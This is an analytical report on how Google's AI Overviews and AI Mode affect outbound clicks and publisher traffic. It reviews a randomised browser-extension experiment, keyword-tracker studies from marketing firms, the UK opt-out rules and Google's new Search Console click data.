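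Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey on Prolific, 1,065 took part. Another 1,574 were ineligible, 447 didn't finish the survey or install the extension, and 581 failed a check of their browsing history. Agarwal and Sen removed the remaining 43 because of problems with their data. Participants had to use Chrome as their only browser and Google as their main search engine. They also had to have visited at least 25 different sites in the previous 20 days, which kept out people who used their computers mainly for paid surveys. Those who kept the extension for two weeks earned a bonus.

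Agarwal and Sen registered the plan for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026) the day before recruitment began, so they couldn't choose their main outcomes after seeing the data. They hoped to recruit about 1,500 people but got fewer. They had calculated that about 125 per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks.

The paper came out in April 2026. A revision in June changed the main figures only slightly but added results on click quality, query types and what happened when the groups switched.

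### The main result and its built-in check

The extension recorded summaries even when it hid them, so Agarwal and Sen could separate the searches in both groups that triggered a summary from those that didn't. When a search triggered no summary, the extension had nothing to hide, so the two groups should have clicked equally often. If the hidden-summary group had clicked much more on those pages too, the likely cause would have been a difference between the people in the two groups or a fault in the extension.

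The table gives the April results. Outbound clicks are clicks on unpaid links to sites outside Google, including the sources in a summary. A zero-click search here is one with no outbound click, even if the person clicked an advertisement.

| Per search | Summary triggered: control group | Summary triggered: hidden-summary group | No summary triggered: control group | No summary triggered: hidden-summary group |
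| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outbound clicks | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% | 50% | 47% |
| Clicks to other Google pages | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Ad clicks | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Only the differences in outbound clicks and zero-click searches for triggered searches were statistically significant. Outbound clicks fell from 0.61 to 0.38, which is the 38% drop in the April abstract. A headline can also describe the same difference as an increase of about 60%, from 0.38 to 0.61. Zero-click searches rose by 18 percentage points from 54%, a 33% increase.

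The hidden-summary group made 0.03 more clicks per search even where the extension changed nothing. That difference could easily be chance. If these people really were slightly keener clickers, a difference-in-differences estimate would subtract it:

0.24 − 0.03 = 0.21 clicks per search

(The 0.24 is the difference before rounding.) Summaries would then have cut clicks by about 34% instead of 38%.

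The sample of 70,132 searches makes the result look more precise than it is, because each person made about 91 of them and people tend to behave similarly from one search to the next. The totals per person give a better idea of the uncertainty. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, the control group averaged 15.95 outbound clicks from searches that triggered summaries, and the hidden-summary group averaged 7.56 more, with a standard error of 2.03. By this measure, summaries reduced outbound clicks by 32%, with a 95% range of very roughly 18% to 42%.

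In the June revision, there were 0.37 outbound clicks per search with a summary and 0.62 without. The share of searches with no clicks was 73% with a summary and 54% without. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports the relative changes as a 39.8% fall in outbound clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches.

After the first two weeks, Agarwal and Sen switched the control and hidden-summary groups. Participants had no more payment coming by then, but about 60% kept the extension, Sen told Seufert in the podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. Search Engine Journal reports that clicks rose among people who lost their summaries and fell among those who got them back. Differences between the groups are therefore unlikely to explain the original result, although the 40% who left may have reacted differently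 to the switch.

### How misleading a raw comparison would have been

The experiment also tests whether searches that trigger summaries would get fewer clicks anyway, which was the worry about Pew's study. In the control group, searches with a summary averaged 0.38 clicks and searches without one averaged 0.63, a difference of 40%. In the hidden-summary group, searches that would have shown a summary averaged 0.61 clicks and the others averaged 0.66. So the kind of search explains only about 0.05 of the 0.25 difference in the control group, and the summaries explain most of the rest.

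The opposite biases from navigational searches and searches for sports scores may have largely cancelled out. The overall bias was small for these people in early 2026, which makes Pew's raw comparison more believable. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, goes further, writing that the experiment "validates" Pew's findings. But Pew's data included phone searches and came from ten months earlier, when Google summarised far fewer searches, and the bias could have been larger then.

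### Which links lost the clicks

Nearly all the loss in clicks came from searches with a summary at the very top of the page, where 85% of summaries appeared in the control group. For these searches, people averaged 0.60 clicks without the summary and 0.32 with it, a fall of 47%. When the summary was lower down, they averaged 0.69 clicks without it and 0.68 with it.

Moving every summary down might not restore the clicks, because Google chose the positions and may put an ordinary result first when that result is obviously what the person wants. People clicked a lot on pages with an ordinary result first, even when there was a summary, so those searches were probably of a different kind. Agarwal and Sen say researchers would have to vary the position at random to find out whether it affects clicks.

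The first ordinary link lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 per search without a summary to 0.12 with one at the top. The second link fell from 0.09 to 0.04 and the third from 0.05 to 0.02, which are slightly larger losses in proportion. In the eye-tracking studies, people looked at the first link for about four seconds whether or not there was an answer above it. Perhaps people still look at the first link when there is a summary but are about half as likely to open it.

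The summary's own sources replaced few of these clicks. They got about 8% of clicks, according to Agarwal and Sen, or about 7% of outbound clicks on searches with a summary, according to Radsch. Taking 8% of the June figure gives

0.08 × 0.37 ≈ 0.03 cited-source clicks per search

Cited sources got only about three clicks for every 100 summaries, though that is three times Pew's 1%. The other links together lost about 0.28 clicks per search, so clicks on cited sources made up for roughly a tenth of the loss.

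The June revision also separates the results by purpose. For informational searches, hiding the summary added 0.26 clicks per search. For navigational and transactional searches, Agarwal and Sen found no significant effect. But few of those searches triggered summaries. Multiplying the published shares gives the number of transactional searches that did:

68,089 × 12% × 6% ≈ 490

That is less than one per person, too few to show that shops and other sellers are unaffected.

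### Age and comfort with AI

Hiding summaries added 0.18 clicks per search for people up to the median age of about 37 and 0.32 for older people. It added 0.15 for people who felt less comfortable with AI tools and 0.28 for those who felt more comfortable. When summaries were visible, the more comfortable people made 0.14 fewer clicks per search than the others. When the extension hid summaries, the difference was only 0.01. This would be expected if people who are more comfortable with AI tools get more of their answers from summaries.

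The differences by age and comfort with AI tools are weaker evidence than the main result. Agarwal and Sen tested five characteristics, and these two differences have p-values of about 0.02, while a standard correction for five tests requires 0.01. The public registration lists age, gender and trust in AI, but not comfort with AI tools. Trust, gender and race made no significant difference.

The experiment's result for age doesn't necessarily contradict Pew's survey, in which people over 65 were the least likely to say they read summaries. The "older" participants in the experiment were mostly middle-aged, and the average participant was about 38.

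### The effect over all searches

Averaged over all searches, the control group made 0.52 outbound clicks and the hidden-summary group made 0.64, a difference of 19%. This is about half the headline figure because most searches triggered no summary. Each average combines the clicks from the two kinds of search:

control group: 0.43 × 0.38 + 0.57 × 0.63 ≈ 0.52

hidden-summary group: 0.41 × 0.61 + 0.59 × 0.66 ≈ 0.64

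Even 19% is probably a little high. If both groups had the same trigger rate of 42%, the affected searches would account for about 0.10 of the 0.12 difference. The other 0.02 comes from pages that the extension didn't change. Without that 0.02, the fall is about 16%.

A website that depends on informational searches could lose far more than the average 16% of its visits from Google, while one that people look up by name could lose almost nothing. The average will also change as Google adds summaries to more searches. Multiplying the new share of searches with summaries by the old effect per search could give a wrong estimate, because people may click more or less than usual on the added searches.

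### The number of searches and clicks on ads

As part of Google's defence, Liz Reid said in October 2025 that ad clicks fall when AI Overviews are on the page but that people make more queries in return, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Watch Google's Liz Reid Interviewed By WSJ On AI Search* (2025). Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in ad clicks or in the number of searches, but their results are too imprecise to rule out what she described.

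People in the control group averaged 98 searches over the two weeks, and those in the hidden-summary group averaged 93. Given the standard error of 8.57, hiding summaries could have led to anything from 22 fewer searches per person to 12 more. AI Overviews had also been available for over a year and a half, so if participants had gradually come to search more because of summaries, two weeks without them might not undo the habit.

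Counting all of a person's clicks avoids part of this problem, because the total reflects both how often they search and how often they click. The control group averaged 51.4 outbound clicks per person, about 15% fewer than the hidden-summary group's 60.1. Extra searching didn't make up for the lost clicks, at least within the two weeks.

The roughly 29,000 searches that triggered a summary produced only about 600 ad clicks, or 0.02 per search. With so few clicks, Agarwal and Sen could have missed a modest effect of summaries on ad clicks.

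### Why satisfaction stayed the same

At the end of the two weeks, participants used scales from 1 to 5 to rate their satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of its information and how easily they found things. The averages were about 4 on all three in both the control group and the hidden-summary group.

Over 95% of people in each group said they hadn't noticed any change to their searches or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen read the comments from people who were unsure and found that none had worked out what had changed. Radsch reports that only one participant thought the study was about AI Overviews. People in the hidden-summary group are therefore unlikely to have adjusted their clicks or ratings to please the researchers.

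In an article, Radsch concludes from the ratings that summaries give users nothing. Agarwal is more cautious in the podcast. He thinks people read a summary because it is the first thing they see, and are just as happy with the links when it isn't there. But he also says a summary might make a search slightly more convenient in a way that people forget by the end of two weeks.

A small benefit would be very hard to detect with these questions, because people were rating Google Search as a whole and most of their searches had no summary. Suppose a summary made a search feel 0.2 points better. Averaged over all searches, that would be

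42% × 0.2 ≈ 0.08 points

About 320 people in each group answered the survey. If their answers had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, which is a guess, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 0.14 points, so a benefit of 0.08 points could go undetected.

The scale did detect a large change in the AI Mode group, where ratings were 1.14 points lower for satisfaction, 1.15 for quality and 0.87 for ease. But people in that group got a different interface every time they searched, and many disliked it enough to leave. Their ratings show that the scale can detect obvious annoyance, but don't show whether it can detect a few seconds saved.

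People can also be equally satisfied after different amounts of effort. One person may read the answer in a summary while another finds it a minute later on a page they opened, and both may give Google four out of five. The registered plan had four primary outcomes, which were time spent on the results page, clicks, scroll depth and time on the page that people opened, but the April version reported only clicks.

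Researchers at Microsoft face the same problem when they test changes to a search engine. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) point out that a search without a click may be a "good abandonment", where the person got the answer from the results page, and that a click may lead to a useless page. They built a measure of whether a session succeeded, which was about 2.5 times as sensitive across about 4,000 experiments as counting how often people come back to search. Reid says Google watches how often people come back, but that would be a poor way to detect a small benefit in an experiment with 770 people.

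People may also have clearer preferences when they can compare search results with and without a summary. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested summaries in an academic search engine, and half of their 30 participants preferred having one.

The ratings make it unlikely that summaries give these users a large benefit that they remember, though summaries could still save them a little time on each search.

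### Google's claim about "bounce clicks"

Google argues that many of the lost clicks had little value. Reid told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 and Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast in April 2026 that summaries mainly remove "bounce clicks", where someone opens a page, sees a fact and goes straight back. Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop* quotes her saying such a person spends "like a half a second on the page". She said that someone who wants to read an article for five minutes still wants to. She published no data to support this on either occasion, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss*.

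If summaries remove mostly bounce clicks, hiding them should bring those clicks back, and the average visit in the hidden-summary group should look worse. For the June revision, Agarwal and Sen compared how often people used the back button to return to the results page, how often a visit ended within ten seconds without any interaction, and how long people spent on the page. None of these measures differed significantly between the groups. About four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds.

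A calculation from the published figures shows how far this is from Reid's description. With summaries, people made 0.37 clicks per search, of which 18%, or about 0.07, were visits that ended within ten seconds. Hiding the summaries added 0.25 clicks. If all of those had been quick visits, the share of quick visits in the hidden-summary group would have been

(0.07 + 0.25) ÷ 0.62 ≈ 52%

If half of the clicks lost to summaries had been visits of ten seconds or less with no interaction, such visits would have made up about 31% of clicks when summaries were removed. They made up about 18%, which implies that roughly four in five of the lost clicks were visits that lasted longer than ten seconds or included some interaction.

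This is good evidence against the claim as Reid put it on the podcast, but it doesn't cover every kind of low-value visit. If someone spends 40 seconds finding one fact on a cluttered page, a summary could replace that visit too, but the ten-second measure doesn't count it as a bounce. Sen also told Seufert that Google may be measuring something else, such as purchases, which the extension couldn't record. Clicks on the summary's own sources might lead to better visits, but there were too few to test.

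In an August 2025 blog post, Reid made the slightly different claim that Google was sending more "quality clicks" than a year earlier. That could be true even if summaries don't improve the average click, because many other things can change in a year.

### What people did in AI Mode

The AI Mode group made 0.36 outbound clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group. Its zero-click rate was 70%, compared with 60% in the control group and 50% in the hidden-summary group.

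Agarwal and Sen treated a whole conversation in AI Mode as one search and counted every click, including those after follow-up questions. A conversation may contain several questions that would have been separate searches on the ordinary page, so this method probably inflates AI Mode's click rate.

But the people who provided these figures were no longer a random group by the end, because many participants uninstalled the extension and some installed another one that forced Google to show its plain Web results. Agarwal and Sen counted participants as having left the group at their first such search. The AI Mode group made 12,507 searches, or about 42 per person, less than half as many as the other two groups, partly because of these departures. The people who stayed probably liked AI Mode more than those who left. Agarwal and Sen point out that this would make the group's low ratings too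 generous. It may also have lowered the group's click rate.

The group also had to use AI Mode for every search, including searches for a particular website, whereas people normally choose whether to use it. Reid says the questions people ask in AI Mode tend to be longer and more complex. The experiment therefore gives only a rough idea of what would happen if Google made AI Mode the default, and provides little evidence about people who open it voluntarily.

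### Why the click rates are so much higher than Pew's

In the control group, 28% of searches with a summary and 50% of searches without one led to at least one outbound click. The figures from Pew Research Center were about 9% and 15%. (The 0.38 clicks per search can't be compared with Pew's percentages directly, because some people opened several links.)

Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers detected clicks. The extension recorded clicks as they happened, but Chapekis and colleagues had to infer them by matching browsing records with results pages from weeks later, so they missed some.

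They also counted visits to results pages, while Agarwal and Sen counted unique searches. If someone opens a link, goes back to the results and then closes the browser, the visit log may contain two visits to a results page and one click, which halves the click rate.

The studies also differed in devices and participants. Pew's panel included browsing on phones, where people click less often. Agarwal and Sen required participants to be active browsers, who may open more links than Pew's panelists do.

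The experiment's click rates seem to be the more realistic ones for desktop computers. In its control group, 40% of all searches led to an outbound click, which is close to the Datos panel's figure of roughly 45% of US desktop searches leading to an organic click.

In relative terms, Pew's results and the experiment's are much closer. Pew's click rate was 40% lower on pages with a summary. In the experiment, the share of triggered searches that led to a click was 39% lower with the summary (28%) than without it (46%). One would expect this if Pew missed a similar proportion of clicks on both kinds of page.

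### How far the results apply

All the participants were in the US, used desktop Chrome and were paid to take part. They also agreed to let the extension run in Chrome's private browsing windows, which many people would refuse. Radsch expects the losses to be worse on phones. That is plausible because a summary fills more of a small screen, but phone users already click less. According to Search Engine Journal, the paper hasn't completed peer review.

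The plan also allowed Agarwal and Sen to exclude people with an "abnormally large number" of searches, but the public registration did not define that number. The June revision covers the same number of people as the April version but about 2,000 fewer searches. The main result hardly changed, so this probably matters little.

The hidden-summary group saw the same pages as the other group, but with the summary removed. If Google stopped producing summaries, it might fill the space with something else, such as a featured snippet, and people would then click less than the hidden-summary group did. Google's use of AI Overviews may therefore reduce clicks to websites by somewhat less than 38% or 39.8% on the affected searches.

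Google could test this itself on millions of people, and Agarwal assumes it has. Google disputed Pew's study but doesn't seem to have replied publicly to this experiment.

There is little other randomised evidence. Xu, Dash and colleagues also assigned summaries at random, but on invented pages where people couldn't open the links. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied real traffic to Wikipedia without random assignment.

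The layout has also changed since the experiment. On 28 August 2026, Google began showing some AI Overviews already expanded, according to *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP*, a post on On-Page.ai's blog. The post calls the 39.8% loss a minimum for the new design, but that is a guess, since no published experiment has tested the new design and Google chooses which summaries to expand.

The same post argues that the loss won't fade as people get used to summaries, because they changed how much they clicked as soon as the groups switched. But a switch after two weeks can't show what people will do after several years. Sen told Seufert that people might learn to scroll past summaries, which would reduce the loss, or Google might move users towards AI Mode, which would increase it.

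## Click-through rates measured by sites and keyword trackers

Publishers and marketing companies estimate that click-through rates fall by 15.5% to 89% on searches with an AI Overview, a much wider range than in the browsing studies. The estimates differ mostly because they count different links and keywords. The best-designed study, by the software company Ahrefs, puts the fall at 58% for the top-ranked page. Since summer 2026, sites have also been able to leave Google's AI features, but this shows a site what its place in the summaries was worth rather than the summaries' overall effect on clicks.

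### How Search Console and a tracker fit together

Search Console shows site owners how many impressions and clicks their site got for each query, but not which queries had an AI Overview. Analysts get that from a keyword tracker, a program that regularly runs a list of searches and records what appears on each results page.

Search Engine Journal's *How Do I Know If AI Overviews Are Taking Clicks* gives the example of a site's link in the results for "best cat food bowls for wet food". In the 30 days before an AI Overview appeared, the link had 12,500 impressions and 400 clicks, a click-through rate of 3.2%. In the next 30 days it had 13,000 impressions and 234 clicks, a rate of 1.8%. Its average position stayed at 2.8, so a drop in the rankings can't explain the loss. Other changes to the page could, so the article suggests also gathering similar keywords that have no AI Overview, such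 as "raised cat bowls".

Click-through rates are measured per link shown, not per search. If a page lists ten links and the user opens one, the ten sites together record ten impressions and one click, an average rate of 10%. A rate of 2% therefore doesn't mean that only two searches in 100 led to a click. Only the relative changes in these studies can be compared with those from browsing panels.

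### The Ahrefs calculation

Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 34.5%* (2025) covers 150,000 keywords that had an AI Overview in March 2025 and 150,000 informational keywords that didn't. Ryan Law, the company's director of content marketing, compared the desktop click-through rate of the top-ranked page in March 2024, before AI Overviews launched in the US, with the rate a year later. He then repeated the comparison for December 2023 and December 2025 in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*.

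| Click-through rate in first position | March 2024 | March 2025 | December 2023 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keywords that later had an AI Overview | 7.3% | 2.6% | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| Informational keywords without one | 5.6% | 3.1% | 7.6% | 3.9% |

The rate for the keywords without AI Overviews also fell by nearly half, so Law couldn't blame summaries for the whole loss. He assumed that the other keywords would have lost the same proportion if AI Overviews had never appeared. For March 2025, that gives an expected rate of

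7.3% × (3.1 ÷ 5.6) ≈ 4.0%

The actual rate was 2.6%, and

(4.0 − 2.6) ÷ 4.0 = 35%

which Ahrefs reports as 34.5%, presumably from unrounded figures. For December 2025, the expected rate was 3.7% and the actual rate 1.6%, a shortfall of 58%.

This difference-in-differences estimate uses proportions. Law could equally have assumed that both groups would lose the same number of percentage points. The expected rate in the first study would then be 7.3 − 2.5 = 4.8%, and the shortfall would be 46%. In the second study, the shortfall would be 56%. The choice matters much more in the first study because its two groups started at different rates.

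The 58% estimate is therefore more reliable than the 34.5% one, and the claim that the impact grew is less reliable than either. Ahrefs' *New Research*, the press release for the second study, says the impact "has worsened sharply", but under the alternative assumption it went from 46% to 56%. The comparison keywords also seem to have changed between the studies, since their click-through rate was 7.6% in December 2023 and 5.6% three months later, before AI Overviews launched.

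By Law's own figures, AI Overviews account for the loss of about 30 of every 100 clicks in December 2023. Another 49 or so would have been lost anyway if these keywords had followed the same trend as the others, and 22 remain (the numbers add up to 101 because of rounding). Law writes that Google now "keeps" 58 of every 100 clicks a top page could historically earn, but his figures don't support that. The 58% is the 30 lost clicks as a share of the roughly 51 that would otherwise have remained.

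Law suggests that older features such as maps, news boxes and featured snippets caused the decline in the comparison group, but he doesn't measure their effect. The main weakness of his method is that Google chose which keywords got summaries. If it chose keywords where people were already losing interest in clicking, he would wrongly attribute some of the resulting drop in clicks to AI Overviews. Law writes that AI Overviews "correlate" with lower rates, but his headline says they reduce clicks and the press release says they "result in" lower rates.

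The estimate is still close to the randomised one. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which also covered desktop searches and began a few weeks after Law's last month of data, the first ordinary link lost about 48% of its clicks when a summary appeared at the top of the page.

Law and the experiment disagree about links further down the page. Law gives falls of 50.8% for position two, 46.4% for position three and 19.4% for position ten, while the second and third links in the experiment lost slightly more than the first. But Law may be measuring something different, because he introduces these figures as an analysis of AI Overviews that appear lower on the page, then discusses them as if they were about lower-ranked links.

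### Amsive's average and the effect of brand names

Guevara (2025), in *Google AI Overviews*, reports that click-through rates fell by an average of 15.49% for about 10,000 keywords with AI Overviews. He works for Amsive, a marketing agency, and the keywords came from ten websites in finance, education, software, healthcare and pets. He doesn't give the dates he compared, and he doesn't adjust for the trend in a comparison group. The first Ahrefs study did, and without that adjustment its fall would have been 64%, so the two companies' raw results differ even more than their headline figures.

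Brand names explain a little of the gap. Click-through rates rose by an average of 18.68% for keywords that included a brand and fell by 19.98% for those that didn't. Branded keywords are probably mostly navigational searches, which usually lead to a click even with a summary. If the overall average is a simple mix of the two groups, about 12% of the keywords were branded, and leaving them out raises the estimated drop from 15.5% to 20%.

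Click-through rates fell more for keywords where the site ranked below third place (27.04%) and most where the results page had both a featured snippet and an AI Overview (37.04%). Guevara nevertheless advises readers to pursue featured snippets, and ends by inviting them to talk to Amsive about their marketing.

### Seer Interactive's changing series

Seer Interactive, another marketing agency, has published three editions of its figures, each with different keywords. For the first, *Google AI Overview Study*, it deliberately picked informational keywords that were "most vulnerable to AI overviews". The second, from September 2025, covered 3,119 informational queries from 42 organisations. Click-through rates on the queries with AI Overviews had fallen 61% since mid-2024, according to the trade publication MediaPost.

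That 61% became the headline. But Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews drive 61% drop in organic CTR, 68% in paid* also reports a 41% fall over a year for queries without AI Overviews. Applying Law's method to these two numbers gives

1 − (0.39 ÷ 0.59) ≈ 34%

or little more than half the headline figure, though the periods may not match exactly.

The third edition, Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), is far larger, with 5.47 million queries from 53 brands, and includes people who were looking to buy something. The click-through rate on queries with AI Overviews fell from 3.2% in January 2025 to 1.3% in December, then recovered to 2.4% by February 2026. On queries without them, it rose from 2.8% to 3.2% and then 3.8% over the same dates. By Law's method, the shortfall was 64% in December and 45% in February. Both figures probably understate the loss, because AI Overviews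 had already been running for eight months when the series began.

Figures from different editions can't be treated as one series. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) notes that one edition put the click-through rate for July 2025 at 0.57% and the next at 1.8%.

Seer Interactive also checked each query for an AI Overview only once, at the end, and applied the result to every earlier month. This undermines two of its explanations, including its suggestion that the click-through rate rose on queries without AI Overviews because Google had taken the less clickable queries out of that group. No query could leave the group in Seer's data, because each one kept the same label throughout.

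The other explanation concerns October 2025, when impressions for brands that AI Overviews cited rose from 15.8 million to 33.1 million. Clicks rose only from 398,798 to 400,271, so the click-through rate halved. Seer Interactive thinks the brands may have earned citations on more queries. Because the labels were fixed, however, the extra impressions must have come from the same queries, and a change in what Google counted is at least as likely.

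In the same edition, informational queries produced about 33,500 clicks per million impressions without an AI Overview, 20,743 when an AI Overview cited the brand and 9,445 when it cited only others. The agency recommends working to earn citations, a service it can sell. Cited brands may get more clicks because they are better known or rank higher, and MediaPost reports that Seer Interactive's researchers acknowledged in the second edition that they couldn't prove citations cause clicks.

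### DMG Media's 89% and the spread of estimates

The highest figure comes from DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail and Metro. It told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that AI Overviews had cut click-through rates by as much as 89% in 2025, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a partly AI-written article that takes the number from a column in The Verge. The 89% is a worst case. The average Ahrefs keyword with an AI Overview lost 78% of its click-through rate in two years, before any correction, so a large publisher could easily find some keywords that lost 89%.

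| Source | What it measures | Subtracts the trend in other keywords? | Fall | Commercial interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guevara | Average for 10,000 keywords from ten sites | No | 15.5% | Amsive sells search marketing |
| Ahrefs | Top position, desktop, to March 2025 | Yes | 34.5% | Sells software that tracks AI Overviews |
| Law | Top position, desktop, to December 2025 | Yes | 58% | Works for Ahrefs |
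| Seer Interactive | 3,119 informational queries, to September 2025 | No | 61% | Sells search marketing |
| DMG Media | Worst case at one publisher | Not stated | Up to 89% | Loses income when readers don't visit |

Only the two Ahrefs studies come close to a causal estimate, because they account for the decline in click-through rates that happened without AI Overviews. The later study is better because its two groups started with nearly the same click-through rate.

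Errors in Google's count of impressions affect the later studies. Google has confirmed that Search Console reported too many impressions from May 2025 to April 2026, as Search Engine Journal notes. That period includes December 2025, one of the two months that the second Ahrefs study compares, and ten of the 14 months in Seer Interactive's third edition. An error that inflates impressions by 25% lowers the click-through rate by 20% even if nobody clicks any less. Law's method cancels the error if it was the same for both groups of keywords. If it was 20% larger for keywords with AI Overviews, the true fall would be

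1 − (0.42 × 1.2) ≈ 50%

instead of 58%.

Google has its own interest in the outcome. In her August 2025 post, Reid dismissed outside reports of dramatic declines in total traffic as often based on flawed methods, isolated examples or traffic changes that occurred before AI features launched. DMG Media's figure can fairly be called an isolated example, but the Ahrefs studies measure clicks per impression on certain keywords, not total traffic.

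### The control that keeps a site out

In June 2026 the CMA imposed its first conduct requirement on Google. According to The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results*, Google must let publishers remove their content from AI search features, credit sources clearly with links, and get publishers' consent before fine-tuning AI models on their content. The same day, Google announced a Search Console switch that lets sites leave AI Overviews and AI Mode. Digiday's *As publishers await click data, Google’s AI visibility push complicates the opt-out* reports that the rules apply only to the UK, but Google opened the switch to sites worldwide on 31 August.

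A site that uses the switch gets no impressions or visits from Google's AI features. Google promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* not to use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. A site can't leave AI Overviews while staying in AI Mode. The choice covers the whole site for now, but Google has until 3 March 2027 to offer control over individual pages.

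Few publishers seem to have tried it. Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, told Digiday in the autumn that "everyone is holding off" until Google released click data.

### One site's test

Cyrus Shepard, a search-marketing specialist, took one site out of Google's AI features and later put it back. Its AI impressions dropped to zero as soon as he removed it. He estimated from the change in the site's overall figures that about 0.9% of AI impressions had led to a click, Search Engine Roundtable reports.

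Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, gives a different number from the same test. The 0.9% is a share of the times that a link appeared in an AI feature, and the 21% is a share of all the site's clicks from Google. Shepard also said that AI features provided about 8% of the site's impressions. If these figures cover the same period, links in AI features got clicks at

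21 ÷ 8 ≈ 2.6

times the site's overall rate, which must have been only about 0.34%. So 0.9% was a good rate for this site.

Shepard was most surprised that clicks on the site's ordinary results also fell. He suggests a "halo effect", in which people who see a name in the summary are more likely to click on it in the results below. Greg Sterling of the research firm Near Media said his company had also seen summaries lead to later searches and clicks, though not consistently.

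There is little evidence for this. At the time, Search Console counted clicks from AI features with all other clicks, so Shepard could see only that the total had fallen. Any part of that fall he attributes to lost AI clicks cannot also be attributed to a halo effect. Because the data come from one site, a busy or quiet month could also explain much of the change.

The average position of the pages that had appeared most in AI features also got worse during the test and then recovered. If those pages had been getting some impressions from summaries at the top of the search results, losing them would worsen the average even if the ordinary links never moved, so the change doesn't necessarily mean Google broke its promise about rankings.

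### Why opting out doesn't remove the summary

When a site opts out, Google writes the summary from other sites' pages. MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* notes that content from those other sites still appears, and Shepard confirmed to Search Engine Roundtable that AI Overviews appeared on the results pages before, during and after his test.

In a hypothetical example, a site gets 100 clicks a day from a group of searches when there is no summary, 60 when a summary cites it, and 50 when a summary appears without citing it. An opt-out test compares the last two figures and shows that the citation adds 10 clicks a day. It can't detect the 40 clicks a day that the site loses even when it is cited, because a summary appears throughout the test.

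The example also shows why a publisher might stay in a feature that reduces its visits. Leaving would bring back none of the 40 clicks and lose another 10. The Decoder argues that even if the top publishers left, Google wouldn't be much affected, because it could still draw on Reddit, Wikipedia and forums.

Letting publishers withdraw individual pages from AI summaries will make better tests possible. A publisher could withdraw a random half of a set of similar articles and compare their clicks with the rest. This would estimate the value of a citation much more reliably than Shepard's before-and-after comparison, but it wouldn't measure the effect of the summaries themselves, because they would still appear in searches for both halves.

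### What Google now reports

When Google's report on AI features launched in June 2026, it showed impressions, pages, countries, devices and dates, but not clicks (*Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). Publishers could therefore leave the AI features before they could find out how many visits they would lose. Southern reports that the CMA's rules also require Google to give UK publishers "transparency metrics" by 3 December 2026, including impressions, clicks and click-through rates for AI features as a group. Google added clicks for sites worldwide two days before that deadline.

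Site owners still can't see which searches their clicks from AI features came from, what position their links had or how AI Overviews compare with AI Mode. Google says it can't reveal individual queries for privacy reasons, according to IBTimes Australia's *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Instead, it is introducing groups of similar queries, with a rough indication of how often the site appeared in AI features for each.

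The new data came with a claim that half of the sites with daily AI impressions get a higher click-through rate from AI features than from Search overall. Independent checks immediately seemed to contradict this. Nati Elimelech, a search consultant, looked at ten sites over 30 days and found an average click-through rate of 2.7% for AI features and 7.1% for web search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*.

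Google and Elimelech can both be right, because Google counts each site once, however small, while Elimelech gave more weight to sites with more impressions. His sites' overall click-through rates ranged from 0.8% to 25.7%, but none had a rate above about 3.3% in AI features. A site with a very low overall rate can easily do better in AI features, but this is almost certainly impossible for a site that people look up by name.

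An average across sites can depend heavily on one site. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, collected data on about ten other sites and found AI click-through rates from 0.09% to 4.74%, with a weighted average of 0.15%. One site provided 92.8% of the impressions. Without it, the average works out at about 0.66%, more than four times as high.

The type of page seems to matter more than the site. Lily Ray looked at over 30 websites and found AI click-through rates often between 13% and 21% for giveaways and sweepstakes, which people have to visit the site to enter. Collections of quotes and captions got almost no clicks from millions of impressions. Software that tests AI answers for marketers also lowers the recorded rates, because it generates impressions that no person saw.

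The new reports also provide a rough check on Shepard's estimate. Marie Haynes, another consultant, writes in Search Engine Journal's *Google's Generative AI Click Reports In GSC* that AI features provided 19.8% of her site's Google clicks in November 2026, up from 7.8% in June. Over three months, her click-through rate was 0.89% for AI features and 0.68% for web search overall. Her figures come from recorded clicks and are close to his 21% and 0.9%, though both sites belong to people who write about search for a living.

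A rising share of clicks from AI features could mean that those features are sending more visitors, ordinary results are sending fewer, or both. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, advises publishers to treat their AI clicks as the traffic they could lose by opting out. Some of those readers might still arrive through ordinary links, so the loss could be smaller. He also notes that Google's reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced.

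## Traffic to publishers since summaries arrived

Google search traffic to news sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025 and by 40% in the year to July 2026, according to the analytics company Chartbeat. The most careful attempt to isolate the effect of AI Overviews found a much smaller loss, about 5% of search visits to English Wikipedia in 2024. That estimate excludes the other causes of decline that Chartbeat's figures include, and Google showed fewer summaries in 2024.

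### What else moves traffic

Traffic is the least direct evidence of how much attention people pay to summaries. A site's visitor count includes only the people who visited. People who didn't visit may have read a summary and stopped, asked a chatbot, or had no question that day.

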